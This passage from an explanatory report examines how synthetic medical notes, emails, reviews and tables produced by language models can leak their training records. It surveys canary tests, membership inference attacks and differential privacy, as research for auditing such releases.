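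A passage that the hospital's staff had pasted into sixteen notes would be about as exposed to someone with the synthetic notes as a passage that appears once or twice would be to someone with the generator. If five hospitals trained a generator together by federated learning and released only notes sampled from it, outsiders would be much less able than any of the hospitals to learn about the training notes.

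The first row of the table, where the canaries were real review sentences, is an exception. At a 1% false positive rate, an attacker who could query the model found 15% of the canaries, and one who saw only the synthetic text found 10%, so keeping the model private gave little protection against the most confident accusations. At a 10% false positive rate the difference was large again, with 80% found by querying the model and 41% from the synthetic text. These canaries were also the ones most like the records an ordinary person would contribute.

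### Traces in pairs of words

The word-pair attack begins by counting, in the synthetic text, how often each word occurs and how often each word follows another. It then estimates the probability that the second word of a pair follows the first:

(times the pair occurs + 1) / (times the first word occurs + V),

where V is the number of different words in the synthetic text. Adding 1 prevents a pair that never occurs from having a probability of zero. The score of a whole canary is the product of the probabilities of all its pairs, so a 50-word canary has 49 factors.

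For example, suppose the synthetic reviews contain 10,000 different words, the word "film" occurs 1,000 times, and a canary contains the words "film limps". If that pair occurs twice in the synthetic reviews, its probability is 3/11,000. If it occurs four times, its probability is 5/11,000, which is 1.67 times as high. Two extra occurrences of one pair could easily be chance, but if ten of the canary's 49 pairs shift by the same factor, the score of the whole canary rises 165-fold.

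Most of the shifts that Meeus and colleagues measured were smaller than this. For canaries planted 16 times among the film reviews, they examined about 685,000 words of synthetic text per model. On average, 29.6 of a planted canary's 49 pairs occurred in the text, compared with 28.0 for an omitted canary. The median pair occurred 4.5 times for planted canaries and 3.5 times for omitted ones.

Longer phrases hardly helped. A 50-word canary contains 47 runs of four words. On average, 4.9 of these appeared in the synthetic reviews when the canary was planted and 4.1 when it was omitted. Some appeared even without planting because many are ordinary phrases, such as "in the first place". Planting sixteen copies of a canary therefore added, on average, less than one of its four-word runs to the synthetic collection. For runs of eight words, the average was 0.1 either way.

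Pairs of words reveal more than longer phrases because they occur often enough for a change in their frequency to show. If training on a canary doubles the chance of each of its next words from 1% to 2%, and the first word occurs 1,000 times in the synthetic text, the pair it begins will occur about 20 times instead of 10, which is easy to notice. The chance that the next three words follow in order rises only from one in a million to eight in a million, so the four-word run will almost certainly not occur at all. Consistent with this, attacks that counted runs of three or four words did worse than the one that counted pairs. The pair attack also improved as the amount of synthetic text grew, because larger counts make small shifts easier to see. Attacks that searched for synthetic records resembling the canary, by shared words or by meaning, reached AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.60 and gained little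 from more text.

Synthetic text occasionally reproduces whole phrases from a canary. The canary that the attack identified most confidently began with a real sentence about a romantic comedy and ended with model-generated text that included the phrase "Embed from Getty Images" twice in a row. The target model's synthetic reviews contained that repeated phrase, within a 52-character passage that matched part of the 296-character canary. Like the target model, two of the reference models had trained on this canary 16 times, but their synthetic reviews contained nothing similar. Such leakage depends partly on luck, so finding none in one run does not show that the same procedure will produce a release without leaks next time.

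A search for copied phrases can also wrongly suggest that a record was in the training data. Of the canaries that the attack correctly classified as omitted, the one it classified with the most confidence mentioned the film *The Sum of All Fears*. The target model was not trained on this canary, but its synthetic reviews mentioned the same film and so shared a 30-character string with it, an example of a phantom disclosure. The word-pair score was still correct because the canary's other word pairs were less common in the target's reviews than in those of the reference models.

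### Why strange records are memorised but seldom repeated

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. It is roughly the number of equally likely words the model would be choosing among at each step. Ordinary prose has low perplexity, and Meeus and colleagues put random strings of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes) at about 100,000. They planted canaries at many levels of perplexity. With access to the model, the attack improved steadily as the canaries' perplexity rose. With only the synthetic text, it improved at first, then got worse, and was no better than guessing for canaries with very high perplexity.

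The two results have different causes. Nothing else in the training data helps a model predict a strange record, so the model has to store details of that record to predict it better. An ordinary sentence is already easy to predict, and many other sentences would have taught the model the same thing. But a memorised record can appear in the output only if the model starts to write it. When prompted for a positive film review, the model starts with words common at the beginning of film reviews, and the memorised nonsense never becomes a likely continuation. Sampling makes the record even less likely to appear, because Meeus and colleagues, like many users of language models, restricted the generator to the most probable words that together made up 95% of the probability.

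This is why testers need special canaries to measure leakage through synthetic text. A hospital might plant random strings in its notes, find no sign of them in the synthetic notes, and conclude that its release was safe, even though its generator had memorised every string. Ponomareva and colleagues conclude that audits of synthetic text need specialised or automated methods.

Meeus and colleagues addressed this with canaries that had an ordinary opening and an unusual ending. They took the first 10, 20 or 30 words of a real record and had Mistral-7B write the rest, choosing words more randomly, while keeping the perplexity of the whole canary at about 31. A model asked for a film review might well write the opening on its own and could then continue with the memorised ending. With 16 copies, the AUC for film reviews was 0.67 for canaries with no real opening, 0.76 with a 30-word real opening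 and 0.74 for entirely real text. For news, the best result was 0.72 with a 20-word opening, compared with 0.69 with none and 0.68 for entirely real text.

The mixed design therefore leaked slightly more than the others by this measure. At 1% false positives, however, entirely real canaries leaked most for film reviews (10.1%, against 6.9% for the 30-word opening), and canaries without a real opening leaked most for news (8.9%). These figures are noisy because 1% of the roughly 500 omitted canaries is only five. The explanation for the design is convincing, but there is only modest evidence that it finds more leakage than a plain held-out sentence.

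The canaries most exposed to one attack were also mostly different from those most exposed to the other. The correlation between a canary's scores in the two attacks was 0.20 for film reviews and 0.23 for news. A hospital therefore cannot learn from an audit of the generator which patients its synthetic notes expose.

### A second language model as the detector

Counting word pairs can miss leakage that is spread across many words. Training on an email about a late propane shipment might make a model slightly more likely to write about railways or delays without making any pair of words noticeably more common. Mitchell and Andrew, at Google, therefore used a second language model to look for traces of their canaries.

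They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, one of Google's openly available models, on about 466,000 emails from Enron, an American energy company whose internal mail became public through a federal investigation. They used LoRA and one pass through the data. For each kind of canary they prepared 6,000 texts, planted a random 3,000 and kept the other 3,000 as controls. In the main experiment they planted ten copies of each, which replaced 6.4% of the real emails. They then sampled 100,000 synthetic emails and ran the detector as follows:

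1. Take a fresh copy of the original Gemma 3 12B and fine-tune it on the synthetic emails, with five passes through them.
2. Calculate how probable each canary is according to this second model.
3. Subtract how probable the canary was according to the original model, on a logarithmic scale.
4. Treat the canaries with the largest increase as members.

If the planted canaries systematically influenced the synthetic emails, the second model picks up some of that influence from all 100,000 emails together. This method needs no reference models and works on the one dataset the organisation intends to release. Training the detector took about four hours on 32 of Google's AI chips, which is expensive for an individual but easily affordable for a company.

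Most of their canaries were also new. Mitchell and Andrew prompted Gemma to write emails that could have come from a large energy company around 2000, and raised its temperature, a setting that makes it choose unlikely words more often. At a temperature of 0.8, Gemma wrote a believable message about track maintenance holding up propane for Midland. At 2.0, one email began as a trader's note and turned into gibberish in several scripts. These canaries require no private text, so a tester can read them, share them and plant them repeatedly. Mitchell and Andrew compared them with real held-out emails, random tokens, the mixed canaries that Meeus and colleagues designed, and two other kinds. The table gives the share of planted canaries that each attack found at 1% false positives, where guessing would find 1%.

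| Canaries | Ten copies, word pairs | Ten copies, second model | Three copies, word pairs | Three copies, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated at temperature 0.8 | 1.2% | 17.2% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Generated at temperature 2.0 | 1.5% | 32.7% | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| Real opening, generated ending | 1.8% | 17.2% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Real held-out emails | 1.4% | 12.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Random tokens | 1.3% | 2.4% | not tested | not tested |

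With ten copies of each canary, the word-pair attack did barely better than guessing, while the second model found up to a third of the canaries in the same synthetic emails. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the word-pair attack, which had no reference models here. Meeus and colleagues found 4% to 10% of canaries with reference models, and Mitchell and Andrew expect that they would improve both attacks. Even so, an organisation that tested these emails only by counting word pairs would have concluded that they leaked almost nothing.

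With three copies, the second model found at most 2.8%. They report no such comparison for canaries planted only once. A steep decline with fewer copies suggests that people whose details occur once in the data face less risk, and that removing duplicates before training would help a great deal.

The second model also recovered some text. Mitchell and Andrew gave it the first 50 tokens of a 60-token canary and had it continue with the most probable tokens. They counted a completion as a success if it was within a set number of changes, from zero to five, of the true last ten tokens, and subtracted the successes on the control canaries to allow for lucky guesses. The second model completed significantly more planted canaries than controls, and did best on those generated at 0.8, whose wording is easier to predict. An attacker would need most of the text in advance, which is plausible. For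 example, someone might have received the beekeeper's referral letter with the diagnosis in the last line blacked out.

With ten copies, an attacker who had the fine-tuned model could perfectly separate planted from omitted high-temperature canaries. Across all types of canary, the attack on the synthetic emails was weaker than the attack on the model. Mitchell and Andrew conclude that keeping the model private and releasing only synthetic data gave significant protection in this setting. It is unclear whether the factor of 8 to 16 would hold with a better detector, because they did not work out how many extra copies would close the gap between the two attacks, and the factor comes from an attack that they found missed most of the signal.

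Their description of the detector is inconsistent. They write that they trained it on the synthetic emails, but their pseudocode adds the planted canaries to its training data. Doing that would have made the test worthless, because the detector would recognise canaries it had seen directly. They probably did not do it, because a detector trained directly on the canaries should have recognised them about as easily as the original fine-tuned model did, and theirs did much worse.

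The type of canary can also determine whether an audit finds a worrying level of leakage. In a separate test with access to the model, Mitchell and Andrew planted each canary once and fine-tuned the smaller Gemma 3 1B with DP-SGD, using so little noise that the formal guarantee was practically meaningless. Only their generated canaries revealed leakage above the level they had set as a cause for concern, while real emails, random tokens and the mixed canaries stayed below it. Random tokens were also hard to detect in the larger model unless they were planted 30 times, probably because LoRA has too little capacity to learn them. This limits the rule that stranger records are easier to memorise, since a record can be too strange for a small amount of fine-tuning to store.

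### From canaries to patients

A successful canary test proves that a procedure can leak. How much an attacker could learn about a particular person depends on how closely that person's records resemble the canaries, especially in the number of copies. With ten copies, when the best detector flags a record as part of the training text, the odds that it was rise by a factor of about 33, which would take an attacker from even odds to 97% certainty. With three copies, the factor is below 3 and the certainty is at most 74%.

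Ten or sixteen copies are far too many to represent a patient who visited once, but may be too few for the beekeeper, whose sixty notes repeat the same history. Those notes are similar rather than identical, though, and some details, such as the name of the drug, recur more reliably than others. Training for longer has a similar effect to planting more copies, because each pass repeats every record. Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, included unusual real records only once and still measured AUCs of about 0.61 to 0.71 with the attack of Meeus and colleagues, but they trained for ten passes on collections of at most 5,102 records. A hospital that trains for many passes on few notes could therefore expose people whose details appear only once.

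Attacks on models show the difference between canaries and ordinary records more directly. In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) attacked the ordinary fine-tuning records of models that they could query. Their attack moves a short window along the text and counts the positions where the fine-tuned model predicts the words better than the original model did. Averaged over eleven datasets, it reached an AUC of 0.84 and found 14.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 5.2% for the strongest earlier attack. These results are serious but far below the near-perfect detection of most planted, repeated canaries.

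They also show why ordinary records are harder to detect. In one of their models, fine-tuning improved the prediction of an average token by 0.393 for members and 0.331 for non-members, on the logarithmic scale that training uses. About five-sixths of the improvement for members therefore came from learning the subject in general and would have happened without the particular record. The rest was scattered across isolated tokens rather than forming memorised passages. This faint trace must also survive random sampling to appear in synthetic text, which therefore probably exposes a person with one ordinary record much less than a canary planted ten times.

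Amin and colleagues object that scores for unusual planted text are hard to translate into risks for real records. When they repeated the word-pair attack on a smaller fine-tuned model, it reached an AUC of only 0.48 to 0.56. Their criticism is fair if the aim is to predict the risk to a typical patient. Canaries are better suited to finding the worst leakage a procedure might allow. The main danger in that use is that a weak detector or a poorly chosen canary makes a leaky procedure look safe.

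Medical notes also differ from film reviews, news stories and business emails because they have standard headings and stock phrases. These give a generator many ordinary openings that could lead it into a memorised detail. A more realistic test for a hospital would be to invent whole patients, each with dozens of overlapping notes, and plant either all or none of each patient's notes. Neither Meeus and colleagues nor Mitchell and Andrew did this.

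## Tests that compare real training records with held-back ones

Canary tests measure what a procedure can leak in a bad case. A hospital that has generated a batch of synthetic notes also wants to know what that batch reveals about the patients whose notes it used. It could search the batch for real patients' details, such as phone numbers, but a good generator writes some real phone numbers by chance.

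### Why some matches mean nothing

Suppose 500 patients live in a district where every phone number starts with the same six digits, which leaves 10,000 possible numbers. A generator learns the six digits, picks the other four at random and writes 2,000 notes with a local number in each. Each invented number has a 5% chance of belonging to one of the 500 patients, so about 100 notes will contain a real patient's number. This would happen even if the generator had not been trained on those patients' records.

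Amin and colleagues give three reasons for such phantom disclosures. The generator may have learned a general pattern from the training records, such as the local area code. The pattern may predate that training, since any large language model can produce text in the format of a phone number. Or the base model's training data may have included the person's details from the web. The hospital doesn't need to know which reason applies if it can measure how often such matches occur.

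People who prompt a model directly can also mistake a guess for memorization. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) re-examined reports of leaked personal details across 32 languages and found that most of the apparent recoveries depended on clues in the prompt. For example, a model given a person's name can often guess their email address. The attacks recovered far less without such clues.

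### Counting matches on both sides of a coin toss

Amin and colleagues measure the chance rate by keeping some real records away from the generator:

1. Toss a coin for each record. Use it if the coin lands heads, and hold it back if it lands tails.
2. Generate synthetic data from the used records only.
3. List the details that occur in exactly one record of the whole collection, counting used and held-back records together.
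4. Find out which of these rare details appear in the synthetic data.
5. Count how many of the matches belong to used records and how many to held-back ones.

If the generator learned nothing from its training records, a match in the synthetic data is as likely to be with a held-back record as with a training record. An excess of matches with training records is evidence of leakage. The test requires no canaries, access to the generator or extra models.

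The choice of details to test depends on what the hospital is worried about. For personal identifiers, Amin and colleagues used a Google tool that flags items such as names, account numbers and contact details. For copied text, they took every run of 11 to 20 words. For preserved meaning, they used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of 768 numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They kept the 5% of records that least resembled their ten nearest neighbours and measured how close each came to its nearest synthetic record. They used these closeness scores to calculate an AUC, with training records as members and held-back records as non-members.

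One collection consisted of LinkedIn job postings. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, rewrote each used posting, with instructions to leave out personal identifiers and avoid reproducing exact sentences. The rewritten postings contained 121 identifiers that each belonged to a single original. If rewriting had revealed nothing, about 60 would have matched postings in each half, but 116 matched used postings and 5 matched held-back ones.

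To allow for luck, Amin and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the share of matches that fall on the used side:

lower bound = (T − √(½ · ln 20 · Σd²)) / ℓ.

Here ℓ is the number of matches, T is the number of those matches that belong to used records, and d is the number of matches in a given record. The sum runs over all records, and ln 20 gives 95% confidence. If the 121 identifiers had come from 121 different postings, the sum would be 121 and the bound would be (116 − 13.5)/121, or 0.85. The published bound is 0.836, so a few postings must have contributed more than one identifier. Both bounds are far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

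The bound also gives a minimum ε. With an even split, a procedure that satisfies differential privacy with a given ε can produce, on average, at most e^ε matches to training records for every match to a held-back one. A share of 0.836 is a ratio of about 5.1 to 1, so ε is at least ln 5.1, or 1.6. The split need not be even. A hospital that already holds back a random tenth of its notes to check its models can use those, and would then expect 90% of chance matches to be to training records.

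The sum of squares matters because copied text comes in clumps. A copied passage of 30 words contains 155 different runs of 11 to 20 words, and the test counts every one. For rewritten comments from the *New York Times* website, the test could not rule out chance, even though 1,358 of the 1,368 matching runs came from used comments. The published lower bound is only 0.308, which implies that the matches were about as concentrated as if three comments had supplied them all. If each comment had a 50% chance of being used, all three would be used one time in eight.

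### Rewriting keeps the meaning

Amin and colleagues rewrote six collections with the same instructions. The table gives matches as used/held-back.

| Collection | Identifiers | Copied runs of words | AUC by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented financial documents | 17/14 | 26,602/1,676 | 0.53 |
| Newspaper comments | none | 1,358/10 | 0.93 |
| Online posts by invented people | 37/2 | 8,293/69 | 0.52 |
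| Profiles of invented people | 1/1 | 23/20 | 0.65 |
| Job postings | 116/5 | 4,492/3,753 | 0.75 |
| Tweets | none | 127/1 | 0.86 |

The model mostly followed the instruction about identifiers. About 33,000 identifiers occurred only once in the job postings, roughly half of them in used postings, and the 116 that got through were less than 1% of that half. The model also copied some passages despite the instruction. The postings had many phantom runs, probably because employers phrase requirements and benefits in predictable ways.

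The synthetic data preserved meaning much better. For newspaper comments, an attacker could guess very reliably that a comment was in the original data if a synthetic comment closely resembled it. Amin and colleagues derive a minimum ε of 5.28 from this attack, which means that such a guess multiplies the odds of membership by at least 196. Even if only one candidate in a hundred were a member, the guess would be right about two times in three.

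The size of this effect is less surprising given that the model was asked to write one paraphrase of each used comment, so only those comments have a synthetic counterpart. A faithful paraphrase will nearly always be closer to its original than to anything else. The AUC also covers only the most unusual 5% of records, and Amin and colleagues found that the gap between used and held-back records shrank when they included more typical ones. However, the beekeeper with a rare disorder is the kind of patient who would be in that 5%.

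One comment complained that football's governing body had never punished three Colombian clubs backed by cocaine money. The closest synthetic comment made the same complaint about the same clubs in different words. This membership attack requires the original comment or a similar one, so it cannot identify the author from the paraphrase alone.

Other pairs that Amin and colleagues present as examples of leakage are less convincing. One matches the profile of Georgia Simmons, a retail sales associate with a credit score of 521, to a synthetic profile of Chloe Simmons, a sales assistant with a score of 612. Their parents' first names, identity numbers and finances all differ. Two profiles written from the same template could easily look this similar, so a comparison with held-back records is needed to tell whether the resemblance is evidence of leakage.

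The near-chance results also need careful interpretation. A program wrote the roughly 56,000 financial documents from 82 prompts, so a held-back document often closely resembles some of those that were used. This similarity makes membership hard to detect, and a hospital whose notes vary more could not rely on it. An average can also hide a serious leak of a few people's data, as *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) argues about generators of health records. For the job postings, an attack that scored each posting by its runs of copied text had an AUC of 0.49, no better than guessing, yet the release contained 116 unique identifiers.

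Amin and colleagues did not test in-context generation. *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (2026) describes a corpus made roughly this way, with 3,137 synthetic social-work notes, each generated using six redacted real examples. Of the 210,039 distinct ten-word sequences in the synthetic notes, only 13 appeared in the 63,142 real notes, and those were stock phrases about voicemails, meetings and bus passes. With so few matches, a held-back group could hardly change the conclusion that the model did not copy. However, a search for ten-word sequences would miss content that the model reworded. The only evidence on that comes from two rough membership tests, which scored below the project's own warning level of 0.55.

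### Fine-tuning, with and without noise

In the second part of their study, Amin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on the used half of three collections, once in the ordinary way and once with DP-SGD at ε = 10. They then sampled 100,000 synthetic records from each model. For comparison, they also ran the canary attack by Meeus and colleagues with 500 planted and 500 omitted canaries, and the last column of the table gives the result.

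| Collection | Training | Identifiers, used/held-back | Copied runs, used/held-back | AUC by copied runs | AUC by meaning | AUC of canary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial documents | Ordinary | 492/271 | 11,942/8,549 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Financial documents | DP-SGD | 15/11 | 7,269/6,424 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Online posts | Ordinary | 39/16 | 3,211/1,903 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
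| Online posts | DP-SGD | 1/2 | 38/35 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Profiles | Ordinary | 356/230 | 322/342 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Profiles | DP-SGD | 0/0 | 0/0 | none | none | 0.56 |

The first of these releases contains 763 identifiers that each belonged to one real document. Counting them all as leaks would be a mistake, because 271 belonged to documents the model had never seen. Amin and colleagues say these phantom matches make up more than 35% of the total, but that understates the share that arose by chance. The used and held-back halves are the same size, so chance should have produced about 271 matches among the used documents too. By that estimate, roughly 540 of the 763 matches were accidental, and training on the documents caused about 220.

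Those 220 are still a leak. But the ordinary fine-tuned model revealed much less than rewriting did about whether a given record was in the data. The highest AUC was 0.63 for the fine-tuned model and 0.93 for rewriting. A fine-tuned generator blends what it has learned from thousands of records and does not have to write a version of each one. The comparison is loose because the two methods used different models, and the highest scores for rewriting came from collections that Amin and colleagues did not use for fine-tuning.

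Two of the published lower bounds for this experiment cannot be right, because they are higher than the share of matches that came from used texts. The paper's formula subtracts something from the number of those matches before dividing by the total number of matches, so the bound can never exceed the share. For copied runs in the financial documents, the share was 0.583 and the paper gives a bound of 0.827. For the online posts, the share was 0.628 and the bound is 0.654. The minimum ε values that the paper derives from these bounds, about 1.6 and 0.6, are therefore also unreliable. The counts do not have this problem, and in both collections more matches came from used texts than from held-back ones.

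With DP-SGD, the excess nearly disappeared. The largest remaining difference was in the financial documents, with 7,269 copied runs from used documents and 6,424 from held-back ones. A gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance if the runs were independent, but they overlap, and the published bound of 0.458 implies that they carry about as much information as 280 separate documents would. With 280 documents, the used documents' 53% share could easily arise by chance. Amin and colleagues also attacked the models themselves. Attacks on the ordinary fine-tuned model reached an AUC of 0.62 for the online posts, while attacks on the DP-SGD models gave results close to 0.50.

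Matches with held-back posts also fell, from 1,903 runs of words for the ordinary model of online posts to 35 for the DP-SGD model. Neither model was trained on those posts, so the drop can't come from better protection of them. The DP-SGD model probably learned less about how such posts sound, so some of its safety probably came from writing text that was less like real posts. Amin and colleagues did not measure how useful the text was.

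Ramesh, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Synthetic Data Generation in High-Stakes Domains*, did measure usefulness. They fine-tuned a model on hospital notes, trained classifiers on the synthetic notes it generated, and tested how well the classifiers assigned diagnoses to real notes. Scores ranged from 0 to 1 and gave each diagnosis equal weight. With the three most common diagnoses, classifiers scored 0.90 when trained on real notes, 0.87 when trained on ordinary synthetic notes, and 0.85 when trained on synthetic notes from a DP-SGD model at ε = 8. With ten diagnoses, the scores were 0.67, 0.61 and 0.40. The noise from DP-SGD lowered scores only slightly when the task needed only common patterns, but much more when it needed rarer ones.

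The profiles are the only collection where a test still found a signal after DP-SGD. The DP-SGD model reproduced no rare identifiers or rare runs of words, so the new tests had nothing to count, but the older canary attack scored an AUC of 0.56, about three standard errors above guessing. This is consistent with the guarantee, since ε = 10 allows an AUC of up to about 0.92. The 500 canaries were also a large addition to a training set of only about 4,000 records. Oddly, the attack did equally well with and without noise. If the planted canaries happened to resemble the profiles more than the omitted canaries did, both scores would rise, although the attack's reference models should correct for most of that. Whatever the cause, a release with no copied details can still carry a statistical trace of its training records.

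Earlier studies looked for planted secrets in text from DP-SGD models. *Synthetic Text Generation with Differential Privacy* (2022) reports that planted personal details did not reappear even when the training data contained 100 copies of each. *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* (2025) repeated the test with five records planted in clinical notes. Three of the five appeared in the synthetic notes when the model was trained without noise, and none did at ε = 8. Five records is a very small sample, and searching for whole secrets detects only the worst leaks.

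Tiny amounts of noise seem to help. In the test where Mitchell and Andrew added too little noise for a meaningful privacy guarantee, leakage was still substantially lower than with clipping alone after the same number of training steps.

### Training a second model on paraphrases

Recipients of synthetic datasets often use them to train models. In that case, the hospital's paraphrased notes might stay with one trusted partner, and outsiders would see only the model that partner trains.

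In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) tested what a model fine-tuned on paraphrases reveals about the original texts. They wanted to know whether an author could prove in court that a company had trained on a book. They had three language models paraphrase texts from five public sources, including Wikipedia and medical abstracts. The paraphrases kept headings and citations. For each passage, they chose from three candidates the one that best preserved the meaning while sharing the fewest words with the original. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, an openly available model, on either the originals or the paraphrases, and ran membership attacks with the original texts.

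With LoRA, the average AUC of eight attacks was about 0.68 for models trained on the originals and 0.58 for models trained on paraphrases. It fell to about 0.53 when the paraphrases also left out headings, names, numbers and dates. The strongest attack, which compares the fine-tuned model with a separate reference model, did better throughout. On scientific papers, it identified 20% of members at a 1% false positive rate when the model was trained on the originals, 7.7% when it was trained on paraphrases, and 1.3% when the paraphrases left out those details. Removing the details without paraphrasing reduced the attacks' success much less. When training changed all the weights, attacks on models trained on paraphrases still reached AUCs of 0.7 to 0.8.

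Paraphrases can expose their originals almost perfectly, as the newspaper comments did, but a model trained on paraphrases exposes them weakly. Most of these attacks rely on familiar wording, which the paraphrasing had changed. The models had still learned the content, since they answered questions about the texts at least as well on average as models trained on the originals. Such a model might answer a question about the beekeeper's illness even if no membership attack worked.

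Zhao and colleagues tested that more directly by adding 100 invented patients with made-up drug names to 5,000 other records, in 1 to 64 copies each. They fine-tuned two models on these records with various kinds of protection, then measured how readily each model produced the drug name when given the start of the record or a question about the patient. Ordinary fine-tuning gave the models the best grasp of medical records but leaked heavily. Filtering out names and addresses first made little difference. Training with DP-SGD at ε = 8 and having GPT-5.5 rewrite the records, with instructions to replace rare details, both kept the drug names hard to guess even at 64 copies. Rewriting damaged the models' medical knowledge less than DP-SGD did.

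That favours careful rewriting, but the secret in this experiment was a strange word that the rewriting model could spot and swap. A patient's history can be unusual because of how ordinary facts combine, and this test had no secrets of that kind. Zhao and colleagues also found a simple privacy check for rewritten data, which is to ask a language model to rate how private the text is. The model's ratings correlated closely with the leakage they measured later (0.89), but its ratings of quality did not predict which data would train the better model.

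### Control groups that mislead

All of these comparisons depend on the held-back records differing from the used ones only by chance. That is easy to get wrong.

The split has to be by person. If a hospital instead assigns each note at random to one half or the other, about thirty of the beekeeper's sixty notes go to the generator and thirty are held back. If the generator then writes a note about a 58-year-old beekeeper with the rare disorder, that note will resemble the held-back notes as much as the used ones, and a real leak will be wrongly classed as a phantom. In the theory behind their test, Amin and colleagues treat everything about a person as one record. However, their collection of online posts has about forty posts for each invented person, and they describe splitting their collections record by record. This may partly explain the near-chance result for meaning in that collection.

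The two groups should also cover the same period. If the used notes are from 2024 and the held-back ones from 2025, an attack can tell them apart by a new drug or a redesigned form, and it will seem to work even if the generator leaks nothing. Ertan and colleagues checked for such differences with an attack that used only the words in each text, without using the model. It scored between 0.50 and 0.53, so their two groups were well matched. Any hospital could run the same check with very little effort.

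These tests can mislead if a language model writes the control group to save valuable held-back records. In *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025) attacked GPT-Neo 2.7B, an older open model, using Wikipedia passages from its training data and passages it had not seen. An attack that treats low error as a sign of membership had an AUC of 0.66. The AUC fell to 0.20 when they replaced each unseen passage with Llama 3.1's continuation of its first 30 tokens. Given a real training passage and a machine-written one, the attack now picked the machine-written one as the member four times out of five.

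The attack treats probable wording as a sign that a text was in the training data, and language models write by choosing probable words. Controls written by GPT-3.5 also misled the attack, giving an AUC of 0.39, which is worse than chance (0.5). A hospital that used such controls could see an attack fail badly and wrongly conclude that its generator was safe.

One attack, which divides the model's error by the compressed size of the text, instead scored higher with machine-written controls. Naseh and Mireshghallah describe it as more robust because its AUC mostly stayed above 0.5, but that AUC rose from about 0.62 with human-written controls to 0.96 with controls written by Llama 2. The training passages and the model under attack were the same, so the higher figure reflects how machine-written text compresses. A hospital relying on that figure would greatly overestimate the leakage. Machine-written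 canaries don't cause this problem if the planted and omitted ones come from the same source, as in Mitchell and Andrew's experiment.

Some studies have no control group. In one test, Ramesh and colleagues counted how often names and other identifying strings from hospital and child-protection notes reappeared in synthetic notes, and concluded that text leaks even with DP-SGD. Without held-back notes, we can't tell how many of those names a competent generator would have written without seeing the originals. Differential privacy also allows a model to learn names that occur in thousands of notes, such as the name of a large agency.

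Mustaquim, Kotal and Yi (2025) ran a similar test on tables in *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic*. They trained six generators, one of them a language model, on each whole table, grouped the synthetic rows into clusters, and measured how close each cluster's central row was to a real row. They treated closeness as leakage, but a cluster's centre describes a common type of person, and a good generator should produce rows near common types. For the language model, more than half of the central rows in a census table were practically identical to a real row. This may mean nothing unless those rows describe rare types of people, in which case it would be alarming.

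The paper's figures suggest that the measure mostly reflects how ordinary a row is. PrivBayes, a generator with differential privacy, had at least 90% of its central rows within a distance of 0.052 of a real row in the same table. Yet the paper's summary reports that fewer than 10% of them were within 0.1, and cites this as evidence that differential privacy keeps synthetic rows away from real ones.

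## Experiments on synthetic tables

Mustaquim and colleagues treated a synthetic row as a leak if it was close to a real one. Closeness is easy to measure when rows are treated as points on a graph, but a language model writes each row as text. That text can repeat most of a real patient's digits even when its values are quite different from that patient's.

### Copied digits

To train a language model on a table, one must first turn its rows into text. *Tab-MIA* (German, Antebi and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of doing this. The same row can become "Alice,30", a line of HTML, or the sentences "Name is Alice. Age is 30."

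The model then writes new rows one token at a time, choosing each token based on everything before it. A long number takes several tokens. If the model has memorised a row, or has it in the prompt, the most likely next digit after "4.3" may be the one in that row. CTGAN and TVAE, two widely used neural-network generators that are not language models, generate all the columns of a row together as numbers, so they have no strings of digits to copy.

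Ward, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Tables Leak*, look for copied digits with edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. Suppose the beekeeper's row gives age, platelet count, red-cell count and haemoglobin, and the hospital releases two synthetic rows that resemble it:

| Row | Text | Edits needed to match the beekeeper's row |
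|---|---|---|
| Beekeeper | 58,812,4.37,146 | 0 |
| Synthetic row A | 58,312,4.37,146 | 1 |
| Synthetic row B | 57,809,4.41,149 | 6 |

Row A differs from the beekeeper's record by one character, but that character turns a dangerously high platelet count into a normal one. Row B differs by six characters, although each of its values is within about 2% of the beekeeper's. A numerical measure would therefore rate row B as the closer match. But any patient with the same disorder might have values like row B's, while a row that repeats 58, 4.37 and 146 exactly was probably influenced by the beekeeper's record.

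The attack measures the edit distance from a real row to every synthetic row and keeps the smallest distance. The smaller this distance, the more likely the real row was among the private records. The attacker needs the released table and a copy of the real row, such as a lab printout, but not the generator or any reference models. Formatting can defeat the attack, because a generator that writes 17.5 as 17.500 adds two edits without changing the value.

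### Rows in the prompt

Ward and colleagues first tested in-context generation. They drew samples of 32, 64 and 128 rows from each of 35 public tables, three times per size, for 315 runs per generator. Two of the generators were language models, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Each prompt to these models contained up to 32 rows and summary statistics for each column, with instructions to generate new rows that were realistic but as diverse as possible. The third generator, TabPFN v2, was trained on tables rather than text. The attack then had to distinguish the example rows from an equal number of held-back rows.

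| Generator | AUC, all runs | Members found at 10% false positives, all runs | AUC, 20 worst runs | Members found with no false positives, 20 worst runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.63 | 28% | 0.97 | 64% |
| TabPFN v2 | 0.58 | 19% | 0.97 | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.54 | 13% | 0.60 | 1% |

The average leak was modest, but in the worst runs of the first two generators, the attack identified more than half of the example rows without wrongly flagging any other row. On a table of baseball statistics, the attack perfectly separated TabPFN's 128 examples from the held-back rows, while attacks based on numerical closeness did not detect the leak.

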